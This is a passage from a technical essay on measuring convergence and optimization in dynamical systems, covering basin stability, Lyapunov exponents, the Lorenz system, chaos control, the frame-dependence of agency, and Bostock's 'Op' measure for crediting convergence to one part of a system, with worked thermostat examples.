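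Entropy ignores distance, so two clusters of outcomes have the same entropy whether they are a millimetre or a mile apart. It can also fall while one variable is diverging. For example, if two variables don't affect each other and have no noise, and one halves at each step while the other grows by half, the area covered by a cloud of starting points shrinks to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its size per step. After ten steps the entropy has dropped by about 4.2 bits, even though differences in the growing variable have become 58 times as large. Reporting the spread of each variable separately would show this divergence, though it can miss combinations of variables that vary together.

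### Basin stability

All of these quantities describe what happens to differences. A measure closer to Flint's definition asks what share of possible disturbances a system recovers from. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, call it basin stability and define it as

S = Vol(B ∩ Q) ÷ Vol(Q)

B is the attractor's basin of attraction, and Q is a region of starting states that the experimenter picks. S is the probability that the system returns to the attractor after a disturbance moves it to a random point in Q.

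Menck and colleagues estimate S without mapping the basin. They draw starting states at random from Q, run the system from each and count how many arrive. For N runs, the standard error is √(S(1 − S) ÷ N), so 500 runs give a standard error of at most about 0.023. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) notes that this error does not depend on the number of variables, which makes the method practical for large systems. If experimenters know that some disturbances are more likely than others, they can draw starting states from that distribution instead of uniformly.

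Basin stability depends heavily on Q. If reaching either root counts as success, the square-root program has a basin stability of 1 when Q runs from −20 to 20. When Q runs from −50 to 50, it drops to 0.45, because every start beyond about ±22.4 escapes. An experimenter can get almost any result by choosing Q, so the choice needs a reason from outside the experiment, such as which disturbances the system is actually exposed to.

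Schultz and colleagues also tested the method where basins have intricate shapes. They simulated a driven pendulum with four main attractors, whose basins interleave so finely along their borders that rounding errors changed where some runs ended. The estimated share of runs reaching each attractor still mostly stayed within one standard error across different levels of numerical precision. The method failed for a mathematical map with three basins so thoroughly mixed that every neighbourhood of a point in one contains pieces of the others, and the estimates varied by up to 50%. The pendulum result is encouraging for the perturbation test because it means that the share of runs reaching a target can be reliable even when individual runs are unpredictable.

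Basin stability does not measure how fast a system returns to its attractor. Without noise, the linear system returns to zero from every starting point for any a between 0 and 1, so a = 0.5 and a = 0.99 both score 1, although with a = 0.99 the system still has 90% of its deviation after ten steps. Morr and colleagues define a finite-time version that counts only starting points from which the system gets within a chosen distance of the attractor by a chosen deadline. With starting points between −100 and 100, a distance of 0.1 and a deadline of ten steps, a = 0.5 still scores 1 but a = 0.99 scores about 0.001. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) calls the same idea basin-time and builds measures on it.

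Volume can also conceal a system's vulnerability to a small disturbance, so Morr and colleagues list the minimal critical shock, the smallest disturbance after which a system might not return. An estimate at the positive root can recover from an upward push of more than 14, but a downward push of 1.41 takes it to zero, where the program stops.

### Steep, narrow basins and shallow, wide ones

Measures based on small perturbations, such as the Lyapunov exponent, can rank two systems in the opposite order from measures based on basin size, such as basin stability. Suppose that in one system, a deviation from the target halves at every step if it is smaller than 1, but the system never recovers if it is larger. In a second system, a deviation shrinks by only 5% per step, but the system recovers from deviations of up to 50. The Lyapunov exponents are about −0.69 and −0.05, so the first system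 appears far more convergent. If disturbances are uniformly distributed from −100 to 100, the basin stabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, so the second appears far more convergent. The exponent depends on how fast small deviations shrink, while basin stability depends on how large a deviation the system can recover from, and these properties can vary independently.

Menck and colleagues give a model of a rainforest in which only the rim moves. Trees help to produce the rain they need, so above a critical level of tree cover C the forest regrows, and below it all the trees die:

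dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC above the critical level, and −xC below it

With a growth rate r of 1 and a death rate x of 0.2, tree cover C settles at 0.8. Small deviations from 0.8 shrink at a rate of r − x = 0.8, which doesn't depend on the critical level. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 0.2 to 0.7, the forest's basin shrinks from 80% to 30% of the possible values of C, but the rate of recovery from small losses stays the same. Someone monitoring only that rate wouldn't see that the forest had become easy to destroy.

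The same paper reports a case where two measures of stability moved in opposite directions, in simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators that can synchronize. Menck and colleagues gradually rewired the networks from regular rings into random networks. As the wiring became more random, the standard score for such networks, which is based on their response to tiny disturbances, improved steadily, but the share of random starting states from which the oscillators ended up synchronized fell roughly exponentially. The standard score reflects how wide a range of coupling strengths allows a stable synchronized state, rather than the speed of return, so the result isn't quite the steep and narrow case. It does show that the networks that score best on a measure based on tiny disturbances can be the worst at recovering from large ones.

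Neither kind of measure is always the better guide. In a predator–prey model that Morr and colleagues studied, the two species at first coexist at steady numbers. As one parameter rises to about 0.398, recovery from small disturbances becomes infinitely slow and the steady state loses its stability. The small-push measure signals this change, but it isn't a collapse, because both species survive with populations that rise and fall in a cycle. They lose the ability to coexist at about 0.423. Basin stability is still well above zero just before that point and then drops abruptly, so it gives no reliable warning of the collapse.

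### Forgetting the start and reaching a fixed region

The word "convergence" covers two properties that people often confuse. Runs of a system from different starting points may approach each other, and every run may end up in a fixed small region. A swinging pendulum has both properties. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* describes how friction gradually removes the differences between starting positions, so that every pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point.

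In the linear example, copies of the system can converge on each other while an outside input alone determines where they end up. Replacing the noise with an input u(t) that is the same for every copy gives x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t). Whatever the input is, copies that start at 0 and 1,000 are less than 1 apart after ten steps and about 0.001 apart after twenty. A constant input of 10 takes all copies to 20, and one of −10 takes them to −20.

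*Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives an example in which copies of a system approach one another but never settle at a fixed position. The input at step k is −k/2 − 1, and a copy that starts at ξ at step 0 is at −k + ξ/2ᵏ at step k. Only the second term depends on the starting position, and it shrinks toward zero. The distance between copies therefore shrinks too, while each copy ends up moving down by about one unit per step.

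The reverse is also possible. Runs that all approach the same path must eventually approach each other, but they can first move very far apart. Tran and colleagues construct a system on a plane in which a reference point moves around a circle. At each step, every run halves its distance from the reference point and rotates around it by an angle in radians equal to its distance before the halving. Two runs that start 1,000 and 1,003.14 units away in the same direction are 3.14 apart. One step later their angles differ by half a turn, so they are on opposite sides of the reference point and more than 1,001 apart. An earlier paper, *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013), proves by similar examples in continuous time that neither property implies the other. It also shows that the two are equivalent when the system stays inside a closed, bounded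 region. In the linear example, if the shared input stays between −1 and 1, any copy between −2 and 2 stays in that range. Forgetting the start then implies ending in a bounded region, though the copies may keep moving around inside it.

Contraction analysis, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published in 1998, is a way of proving that a system's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state. For one variable, suppose that at every state and every time, the next state changes by at most 0.9 units per unit of change in the current one. The line between any two states can be divided into tiny pieces, each of which shrinks by at least a tenth per step, so the distance between the two states does too. With more variables, the largest singular value of the Jacobian has to stay below some fixed number less than 1. This only has to hold in some suitable set of units, which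 may vary from state to state within limits. The system with x and y fails the test in metres but passes once y is in decimetres, which proves that the effect of every push dies out despite the temporary fourfold growth.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) states the resulting guarantee for any two trajectories ξ₀ and ξ₁:

‖ξ₁(t) − ξ₀(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−αt) ‖ξ₁(0) − ξ₀(0)‖

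C and α are positive constants. The inequality contains no target, whereas Lyapunov's older method tests stability around a particular resting point. Lohmiller's thesis, *Contraction analysis of nonlinear systems*, which Slotine supervised, presents it as an advantage that convergence and limit behaviour are "in a sense treated separately". An engineer can prove that all trajectories merge without knowing where they go, but someone looking for a target needs to know where they end up.

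The method also fails for systems with several targets. The square-root program as a whole can't pass the test, since starting estimates of 1 and −1 lead to different roots. It passes when estimates are restricted to the interval from 1 to 5, because each iteration shrinks a small difference between two estimates to between 0.708 and 0.996 of its size, and no estimate leaves the interval.

A system can follow an input and still have a target, as the heat-seeking missile does. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues describe contracting algorithms that track the best solution to a problem as the problem changes. They show that the long-run error is at most proportional to the speed of the change and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate. Likewise, in the linear example, if the input rises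 by v per step, every copy ends up trailing by v ÷ (1 − a)² behind the point where it would rest if the input stopped changing. That is 4v for a = 0.5 and 100v for a = 0.9.

An experimenter who varies only the starting state can't tell a fixed target from an input shared by all the runs. If the outside conditions also vary from run to run, cups of tea end up at different temperatures, while rooms with thermostats still reach the same one.

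## Systems that converge and diverge at the same time

As the example of falling entropy showed, a system can shrink differences in one variable while enlarging them in another. A more extreme case is a map with two variables that multiplies x by 0.2 and y by 3 at every step:

(x, y) → (0.2x, 3y)

A patch of starting points keeps 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of its area at each step, so about 0.6% of its original area remains after ten steps. Over those ten steps, a gap in x shrinks to a ten-millionth of its size and a gap in y grows 59,049 times. A patch one metre square becomes a strip 59 kilometres long and a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide.

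An experimenter who records only x finds that every run ends near zero, while one who records only y finds that the runs scatter, and both are right. This map has no attractor, because y grows without limit unless it starts at exactly zero. But systems that stay within a bounded region can be just as ambiguous, as the Lorenz system shows.

### The Lorenz system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published his equations in 1963 as a simplified model of air heated from below. In them, x is the strength of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and falling air, and z describes how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With the usual settings (σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28), they are

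dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Any cloud of starting states shrinks in volume at the same rate everywhere. The rate is the sum of the coefficients with which each variable damps itself, 10 + 1 + 8/3, or about 13.67, so in one unit of time the cloud shrinks to about a millionth of its volume. The trajectories also stay within bounds. *Sincronização em Redes Complexas* (2013) proves that every trajectory starting outside a certain ellipsoid enters it and remains there. The same is true of a ball of radius 40 around the point (0, 0, 38), since any trajectory outside it moves toward its centre.

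Inside this region, however, neighbouring trajectories separate. Hartl (2003) calculated the three Lyapunov exponents as 0.9053, zero and −14.572 in *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations*. *Lyapunov analysis of strange pseudohyperbolic attractors* (2018) gives almost the same values: 0.906, about zero and −14.573. The exponents must add up to −13.67 because their sum is the rate at which volume changes. Over one unit of time, a tiny ball of starting states stretches on average to about 2.5 times its length in one direction and flattens to half a millionth of its thickness in another. The zero exponent corresponds to perturbations along the trajectory, which only make a run earlier or later.

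Stretching can continue forever in a bounded region because the flow also folds. Trajectories circle one of two points, cross over to circle the other and come back, tracing the two wings of a butterfly-shaped strange attractor. Nearby trajectories approach the attractor, as *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) explains, but the motion on it never repeats.

A basin test would classify the system as convergent, but a local test would classify it as divergent. The attractor's basin stability is 1 for any region of starting states, because the states that don't lead to the attractor have zero total volume. If two runs start 10⁻⁸ apart, the gap doubles about every 0.77 units of time. After about 24 units, the runs are typically about 20 apart, roughly the distance between two points picked at random from the attractor.

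We also can't tell from the spread of many runs whether the runs approach each other. In the noisy linear system with a = 0.5, the final variance did not depend on the initial variance, which seemed a good sign of convergence. But this is also true of the Lorenz system, where x eventually ranges from about −20 to 20 whether the starting states fill a region a thousand units wide or a thousandth of a unit wide. Copies of the linear system that share the same noise approach each other, while copies of the Lorenz system move apart even without noise.

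Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra (2017), in *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow*, explain why the local test can't replace the basin test. Lyapunov exponents come from tiny deviations around trajectories already on the chaotic set, so they don't measure how strongly that set attracts trajectories from elsewhere. If ρ is lowered from 28 to about 24.06, the chaotic set stops being an attractor, but the exponents don't indicate that this is about to happen. Between 24.06 and 24.74, the chaotic attractor coexists with two stable resting points, so the result of a basin test depends on where the runs start.

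### The size of the disturbance

Even when the system and the distance measure are fixed, the result depends on the size of the perturbation. Two Lorenz runs that start 1,000 apart end up less than 80 apart, because both enter the same ball of radius 40. Runs that start a hundred-millionth apart end up about 20 apart. The gain is therefore below 0.08 for the large perturbation and about two billion for the small one.

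Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent in *Predictability in the large* to deal with this. It gives the growth rate of the difference as a function of its size δ, and equals the ordinary exponent when δ is very small. In turbulent flow, they found that it is inversely proportional to δ² over a wide range of sizes, so halving the difference quadruples its growth rate.

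If the growth rate is c/δ², an error takes a time of (Δ² − δ₀²) ÷ 2c to grow from δ₀ to Δ. That time never exceeds Δ² ÷ 2c, however small δ₀ is, so reducing the initial error cannot extend a forecast beyond that limit. In the Lorenz system, by contrast, every tenfold reduction of the initial error postpones the failure of a forecast by another 2.5 units of time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) note in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids have a limit of this kind. The formula does not apply to errors smaller than the fluctuations of the smallest eddies, where viscosity dominates and errors grow exponentially. But in the atmosphere those fluctuations are far smaller than any error a forecaster could hope to achieve.

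Some systems have the opposite pattern, in which tiny differences die out and larger ones spread. Politi and Torcini (2009), in *Stable chaos*, review chains of coupled variables that behave this way. Each chain eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but the average time this takes can grow exponentially with the chain's length, and with 100 elements it is too long to observe in practice. For one such system, *Linear and nonlinear information flow in spatially extended systems* reports an exponent of −0.105 for very small differences and positive growth rates for larger ones. An experimenter who tested only very small disturbances would conclude that the system corrects disturbances, even though a larger one would spread along the whole chain.

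### How long to wait

Billiard balls scatter while they move, and then they all stop. In *Slim Fractals*, Chen, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) place billiards, dice, pinball and chemical reactions approaching equilibrium in a large class of systems that lose energy and receive none. All motion in such a system must end, so no trajectory can be chaotic forever, but the system may be extremely sensitive to small differences for a while.

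*Doubly Transient Chaos* (Motter, Gruiz and colleagues, 2013) simulated a pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets. Friction eventually brings the bob to rest near one of them. The study followed 20,000 pairs of runs that began close together and ended at different magnets. While a pair was separating, the gap grew at an average rate of 0.68, roughly doubling in each unit of time. Someone who compared the runs at that stage would find divergence, but the runs later converge on three states, in which the bob is at rest near one of the magnets.

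The Lorenz equations behave similarly at lower values of the parameter ρ. *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations* (2016) reports that when ρ is between 13.93 and 24.06, trajectories move chaotically for a time, and then almost all of them spiral into one of two fixed points.

A short experiment can also make a chaotic system look convergent if it happens to cover a period when differences shrink. According to *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents*, a chaotic trajectory can have a negative exponent over a limited period, and a non-chaotic one can have a positive exponent. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) reports that the finite-time exponent can also vary a lot from place to place on one attractor.

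Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. Hartl points out that the gap between two Lorenz runs stops growing once it is as large as the attractor allows, so the logarithm of the gain divided by the elapsed time falls toward zero. For a gap that started at 10⁻⁸ and can't exceed 50, the estimate after 5,000 units of time is at most 0.0045 instead of 0.905. The usual remedy is to record how much the gap has grown whenever it gets too large, shrink it back to its original size, and add up the logarithms of the growth at the end. This gives the correct exponent for tiny differences, but it doesn't show what happened to the actual runs, as the unadjusted comparison does.

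### What to record

Changing units can't alter a Lyapunov exponent, but a more drastic change of scale can alter how a system appears to behave. The table shows the gap between two runs of the two-variable map, one starting with y at 1 and the other with y at 2, in three quantities that someone might record.

| Quantity recorded | Gap at the start | Gap after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 59,049 |
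| Natural logarithm of y | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| y ÷ (1 + y) | 0.17 | 0.0000085 |

The same runs diverge in y, stay the same distance apart in log y, and converge in y ÷ (1 + y). People use these quantities in practice. Economists often plot incomes on logarithmic scales, and y ÷ (1 + y) is the share of the total held by a growing population of size y that lives beside a constant population of size 1. If an invading species starts at a different size in each of two runs, it still ends up with nearly 100% of the total in both.

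The trick works because y grows without limit, so the new scale can compress the gap more and more. It fails on the Lorenz attractor because the attractor is bounded, and in a bounded region a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can stretch or compress small distances only by factors within fixed limits. Like a change of units, these factors don't affect the long-run average. The exponent of 0.905 is therefore a property of the flow, not of the axes used to plot it. But an experimenter who records only one variable, or a summary such as whether x stays between −20 and 20, discards information and can still miss the divergence.

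### Close to a boundary

As in the square-root program, a small push near the edge of a basin can change which attractor a system reaches. The magnetic pendulum's basins have much more intricate edges, where thin strips of all three lie side by side.

If an experimenter can set the starting state only to within ε, the outcome is in doubt for any starting state within ε of a boundary. The share of starting states in doubt is roughly proportional to ε^θ. For a smooth boundary, θ is 1, so halving ε halves that share. For a fractal boundary, which shows new detail at every magnification, θ is less than 1. If θ is 0.2, the experimenter has to reduce ε by a factor of 32 to halve the share.

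For the pendulum, Motter and colleagues found that θ rises very slowly toward 1 at finer scales. Chen and colleagues then tested whether boundaries like these are true fractals by simulating a ball on a smooth, motionless roulette wheel with three slots. On one shape of wheel, new strips kept appearing down to a scale of about 10⁻³¹, the limit of the calculation. On another, the boundary near the point they examined became simple below about 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody can place a real ball that accurately, so a perturbation experiment could not detect the difference.

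Whether the pendulum converges also depends on the target set. If the target is "at rest near any magnet", every run reaches it. If the target is one particular magnet, a third of the runs reach it, provided the starting region is symmetric with respect to the three magnets.

### Steering by means of sensitivity

Chaotic systems can be controlled, even though their sensitivity to small differences seems to rule it out. Dubé and Després, in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recall the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that chaotic motion is uncontrollable because a small disturbance leads only to some other chaotic motion. They write that opinion changed in 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a method of controlling chaos with small adjustments.

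The method uses the infinitely many periodic orbits that a chaotic attractor typically contains. These orbits are all unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but it eventually passes close to each of them. The controller chooses one orbit and, when the system comes near it, slightly changes one of the system's settings so that the next pass lands on a path leading into the orbit.

Near the chosen orbit, the system can behave much like the two-variable map. Let x and y be its distances from the orbit, measured once per circuit, and let u be the effect of the adjustment:

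(x, y) → (0.2x, 3y + u)

Suppose the controller can only set u between −0.03 and 0.03. It does nothing until y is within 0.01 of zero, then sets u to −3y. On the next circuit y is zero, and x shrinks without help. In practice, the controller has to keep measuring and correcting. If its reading of y is off by 0.001, the next value of y is off by 0.003, which it must correct on the following circuit before the error grows.

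Sensitivity helps the controller in two ways. The system's own wandering brings it close to the target, so the controller never has to push it far. The system also amplifies small changes, so an early nudge can have a large effect. A nudge of 1/59,049 is enough to move y by one unit ten steps later, whereas a system in which deviations halve at each step would need a nudge of 1,024.

*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) demonstrates this with the Lorenz equations. Its controller uses small perturbations to keep the trajectory in one wing of the butterfly-shaped attractor, and the further ahead it plans, the smaller the perturbations can be. But planning ahead requires good forecasts. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticizes earlier work on weather modification for treating one simulated future as the truth,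 even further ahead than anyone could predict the weather. Small interventions that seem effective in such a simulation may not work in the real atmosphere.

A controller can make runs converge on a chaotic path. *Controlling Chaos using an Exponential Control* uses different settings of the Lorenz equations, for which the exponents are 1.37, zero and −22.37. The controller compares z with its value on a chosen chaotic trajectory and continually adjusts one coefficient according to the difference. With a suitable adjustment strength, all the exponents become negative and runs from different starting states converge on the chosen trajectory, although each run viewed alone still looks erratic.

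These experiments complicate the contrast between steering and amplifying, because the push on the billiard table and the controller's nudge are both small changes with large effects. The difference is that the controller's nudge depends on the current state. A test of the Lorenz equations alone will show divergence, while a test that includes the controller will show convergence, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as the system before running the test.

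### Whose verdict is it?

That decision is one of four on which every judgement about agency depends, according to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. To judge whether a system has it, an observer must draw a boundary around the system, choose the causal variables that show whether it is the source of its actions, adopt a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these commitments a reference frame and argue that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Without a principle to exclude trivial goals, for example, one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

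Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They mainly criticize a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system by how well the assumption that it maximizes a given utility function predicts its behaviour. One of their objections is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just food, and it might want it now or be willing to wait. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit.

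The black hole is also a problem for the perturbation test, because its outcomes converge completely. The question about cheese is easier, because further perturbations would help answer it. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread, or delay the meal, and see whether the mouse still comes. No finite set of changes will distinguish between all possible descriptions of the goal, but each change can rule some out.

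One reply to both papers is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and standing still relative to a passenger, and both measurements are correct. Likewise, once an experimenter has specified the system, the outcome variable, the range of disturbances and the time allowed, whether the outcomes converge is a question of fact. Anyone can repeat the experiment and show that the first answer was wrong. Abel and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only that a measurement of agency needs a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard partly agree, since they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions explicit and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

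The reply answers the objection that convergence is merely subjective. Some results, such as the Lorenz exponents, hold across a wide range of frames. Flint's requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin also excludes some trivial frames, such as one in which a rock has the goal of being a rock.

But the comparison with speed is limited, because physicists can convert a speed relative to the track into a speed relative to the passenger, while there is no general rule for converting the result of a local test into the result of a basin test, or a result at one time limit into a result at another. Two experimenters with different frames may both be right without being able to derive one answer from the other. A dishonest experimenter can also look for a frame that gives the desired answer, such as y ÷ (1 + y) instead of y. Stating the frame makes this choice visible but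 doesn't show that it was a bad one.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention one option, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, of preferring frames that help to predict or explain. This seems the best option for the perturbation test. It helps even with the simplest example, a room with a thermostat, where differences in temperature die out but the positions of the air molecules diverge. An observer who records the temperature can predict the result of disturbances that nobody has tried yet, while an observer who records the molecules can't predict where any of them will be. That is a good reason to prefer temperature and not a matter of taste, although it depends on what the observer wants to predict. The same standard gives a mixed answer for the Lorenz system. Someone who knows the attractor can predict that x will be between about −20 and 20 long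 after a disturbance, but not whether it will be positive or negative.

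## Crediting convergence to one part of a system

A record of a room's temperature shows whether the room returns to 20 °C after a disturbance, but not what brings it back. The thermostat is the obvious candidate, but the walls contribute too. The warmer a room is, the faster it loses heat through them, so part of the temperature change caused by a disturbance would fade even without a thermostat. Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't separate the thermostat's contribution from that of the walls.

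Removing the thermostat doesn't show how much of the convergence it causes either. If a room has an electric heater with no sensor that gives out one kilowatt day and night, removing the heater would make the room much colder, even though it does nothing to counteract an open window. To find out what a thermostat's corrections achieve, an experimenter has to stop it from responding to the disturbance while leaving its ordinary heating in place.

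### Replaying what a part did

In 2022, J Bostock proposed a way to credit convergence to one part of a system, A, on the online forum LessWrong. The method compares three runs of the same system. In the first, the system is undisturbed, and the experimenter records everything A does. The second starts with a small change to one variable, and everything responds freely. The third starts with the same change, but the experimenter freezes A, making it repeat exactly what it did in the first run.

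Let D(free) be the final difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs when A can respond, and D(frozen) the final difference when it can't. Then

Comp = D(free) ÷ D(frozen)

Op = −ln |Comp|

If A's responses halve the final difference, Comp is ½ and Op is 0.69. If they double it, Comp is 2 and Op is −0.69. Op is positive when A reduces differences, which Bostock calls optimizing, and negative when A amplifies them. Because Op uses the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. Strictly, Comp is a ratio of two derivatives, because both differences are taken in the limit of a vanishingly small change.

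For a simple thermostat we can work out Op by hand. Suppose the thermostat heats or cools the room in proportion to its distance from 20 °C:

dR/dt = −k(R − 20)

If the room starts δ degrees warmer than in the undisturbed run, the extra warmth decays at a rate k, and δe^(−kt) remains after a time t. If the thermostat is frozen, it delivers the same heat as before, nothing acts on the extra warmth, and the difference stays at δ. So Comp is e^(−kt), and

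Op = kt

If any difference also fades through the walls at a rate c, the free difference becomes δe^(−(k+c)t) and the frozen one δe^(−ct), but their ratio is still e^(−kt). For example, with k = 0.5 and c = 0.2 per hour, a difference of 4 °C shrinks in four hours to 0.24 °C if the thermostat responds and to 1.8 °C if it doesn't. Op is kt = 2, which excludes the walls' effect. The choice of units doesn't matter either, because Comp compares two differences in the same variable at the same time.

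Freezing the thermostat and holding the temperature constant are different interventions. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that people in biology, engineering and causal analysis commonly describe control as keeping a variable constant, although typical feedback mechanisms don't do that. A thermostat can only correct a temperature that has already moved, so an experimenter who clamped the room at 20 °C would learn nothing about the thermostat.

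As Bostock (2023) points out in *Mathematically defined optimization captures a lot of useful information*, a part that doesn't depend at all on the disturbed variable scores exactly zero, because freezing it changes nothing. The heater with no sensor therefore scores zero, and so does Filan's liver, as long as a pay cut doesn't affect it, even though removing the liver would end the person's income.

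However, the score doesn't measure where the room ends up. Bostock simulated a room that started at 35 °C with a thermostat set to 25 °C, a k of 0.01 per step and 1,000 steps, which gives a kt and a score of 10. Doubling k doubled the score. Adding a "comically large" regular swing in temperature didn't change the score, because the same swing occurs in all three runs and cancels out. Bostock thought this was probably because the model was so simple, but it is also a limitation of the measure. If the swing repeats every 63 steps, this thermostat reduces its size by only about half a percent, and the room still gets very hot and very cold. The thermostat still scores 10 because it erases a difference in starting temperature.

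### A thermostat with limited power

Real heaters and coolers have a maximum output, so in Bostock's next model the thermostat changes the temperature by at most p degrees per unit of time. Within θ degrees of the set point, its output is proportional to the error, and beyond that it runs at full power. With a set point of 25 °C and both p and θ equal to 1, the results after ten units of time are as follows.

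| Starting temperature | Final temperature | Comp | Op |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 °C | 25.0 °C | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 30 °C | 25.0 °C | 0.0025 | 6 |
| 34 °C | 25.1 °C | 0.135 | 2 |
| 40 °C | 30.0 °C | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the thermostat scores zero even though it has cooled the room by ten degrees, because Op depends only on small differences and the thermostat doesn't respond to them at full power. A room that started at 40.1 °C would also have cooled by exactly ten degrees, so the difference in starting temperature would have persisted.

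Bostock dealt with this by adding up 1 − Comp over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. The total was 19.961 with p and θ both at 1. Reducing θ to 0.5 gave 19.611, and reducing p to 0.5 instead gave 9.980. Bostock noticed that these totals are all close to 2pt, which is 20 in the first two cases and 10 in the last.

When the thermostat is frozen, the gap between neighbouring starting temperatures never changes, so Comp is the factor by which the working thermostat shrinks that gap. Adding up 1 − Comp therefore gives the total narrowing of the range. In ten units of time at full power, the top of the range falls from 45 to 35 °C and the bottom rises from 5 to 15 °C, so the range narrows by pt at each end. The width of the band makes no difference as long as neither end reaches it. The small shortfalls in Bostock's figures presumably come from calculating in steps.

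This total measures the thermostat's strength better than Op at any one starting point does, but it again requires someone to choose a range of starting points, which the local measure avoided. The total can never exceed the width of that range.

Bostock suggests in the 2023 summary that Op tends to be high in situations that are good for the optimizing part, and that this might offer a way to encode what is good for humans. The table fits this suggestion, since the room that starts nearest the set point has the highest score. But the pattern depends on the limit on the thermostat's power. The unlimited thermostat has an Op of kt at every temperature, so its score contains no information about its set point.

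### Convergence with a negative score

Bostock also tried the method on the Lorenz equations, with x as part A. The post prints one equation with its sign reversed, giving the rate of change of x as σ(x − y) instead of σ(y − x), the form in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Lorenz System*. The simulations must have used the correct form, because Bostock's runs settled on the origin at ρ = 0.8, and the reversed sign would make the origin unstable there. The post also describes three stable resting points for ρ between 1 and 24.74, but only two are stable. According to notes from the University of Toronto, the origin loses its stability at ρ = 1, where the other two points appear, and those two remain stable up to about 24.74. Neither mistake affects the results, which are for ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 28.

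At ρ = 0.8 every run settles at the origin, so a basin test would show perfect convergence. But when Bostock changed the starting value of y, the Op of x was negative for both y and z. Bostock found the mathematics hard to interpret and suggested that changes in the variables somehow compound one another.

A calculation for states near the origin helps explain the result. With x frozen, a small difference in y fades at a rate of 1, so 0.7% of it is left after five units of time. With x free to respond, x takes on much of the difference and feeds it back into y. The difference then fades at a rate of only about 0.18, and 37% of it is left after the same time. Comp is about 54 and Op is about −4. The system converges because each variable damps itself. It would converge faster if x stopped responding to y, so an experimenter who credited x with part of the convergence would have the sign of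 its effect wrong.

Changing the starting value of z instead briefly gave the free and frozen differences opposite signs, which made Comp negative. Bostock reports complex values for Op because a negative number has no real logarithm. The absolute value in the formula should prevent this, so the calculation presumably left it out. Putting it back gives a real number but hides overcorrection. If A turns a difference of +1 into −0.5, it gets the same score as if it had left +0.5.

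At ρ = 28, where the system is chaotic, Op fluctuated wildly but was negative most of the time. The negative trend follows from the equations. With x frozen, the distance between two runs in y and z shrinks at a rate of at least 1, whatever x is doing. With x free, small differences grow at an average rate of about 0.9, the largest Lyapunov exponent. Op should therefore fall by at least 1.9 per unit of time on average. It fluctuates because a difference in one variable keeps crossing zero, and the logarithm spikes up or down each time.

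Bostock also tried counting only the behaviour of x up to time 10 as part A. After time 10, x responds freely in both disturbed runs, the two differences grow at the same average rate, and Op stops falling. Bostock considered this a good sign, since something that acts for a limited time should have a limited influence. Shrinking the initial change from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ gave mostly consistent results, but longer runs need smaller initial changes, because a difference of 10⁻⁵ grows as large as the attractor allows after about 16 units of time, and the ratio then no longer approximates Comp.

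### Backups and chains

Suppose a room has a main thermostat and an equally strong backup, which acts only when the main one fails to correct the temperature. Somebody warms the room by 4 °C, and the main thermostat, with k = 0.5 per hour, reduces the difference to 0.54 °C in four hours. If we freeze the main thermostat and repeat the disturbance, the backup makes the same correction, and 0.54 °C remains again. Comp is therefore 1, and the main thermostat gets a score of zero even though it made the whole correction in the first run.

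The backup also scores zero, because it never acts while the main thermostat is working. If the experimenter freezes both, the whole 4 °C remains, so the pair scores 2. If the backup waits an hour before acting, the main thermostat scores 0.5, which credits it only for its one-hour head start. The problem comes from redundancy, not from having two thermostats. If both work all the time at a rate k, each scores kt and the pair scores 2kt, so the individual scores add up as they should.

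Parts that work in a chain have the opposite problem. A thermostat's sensor, its switch and the heater must all respond before the room warms. Freezing any one of them stops the correction, so each part scores kt, but all three together also score only kt.

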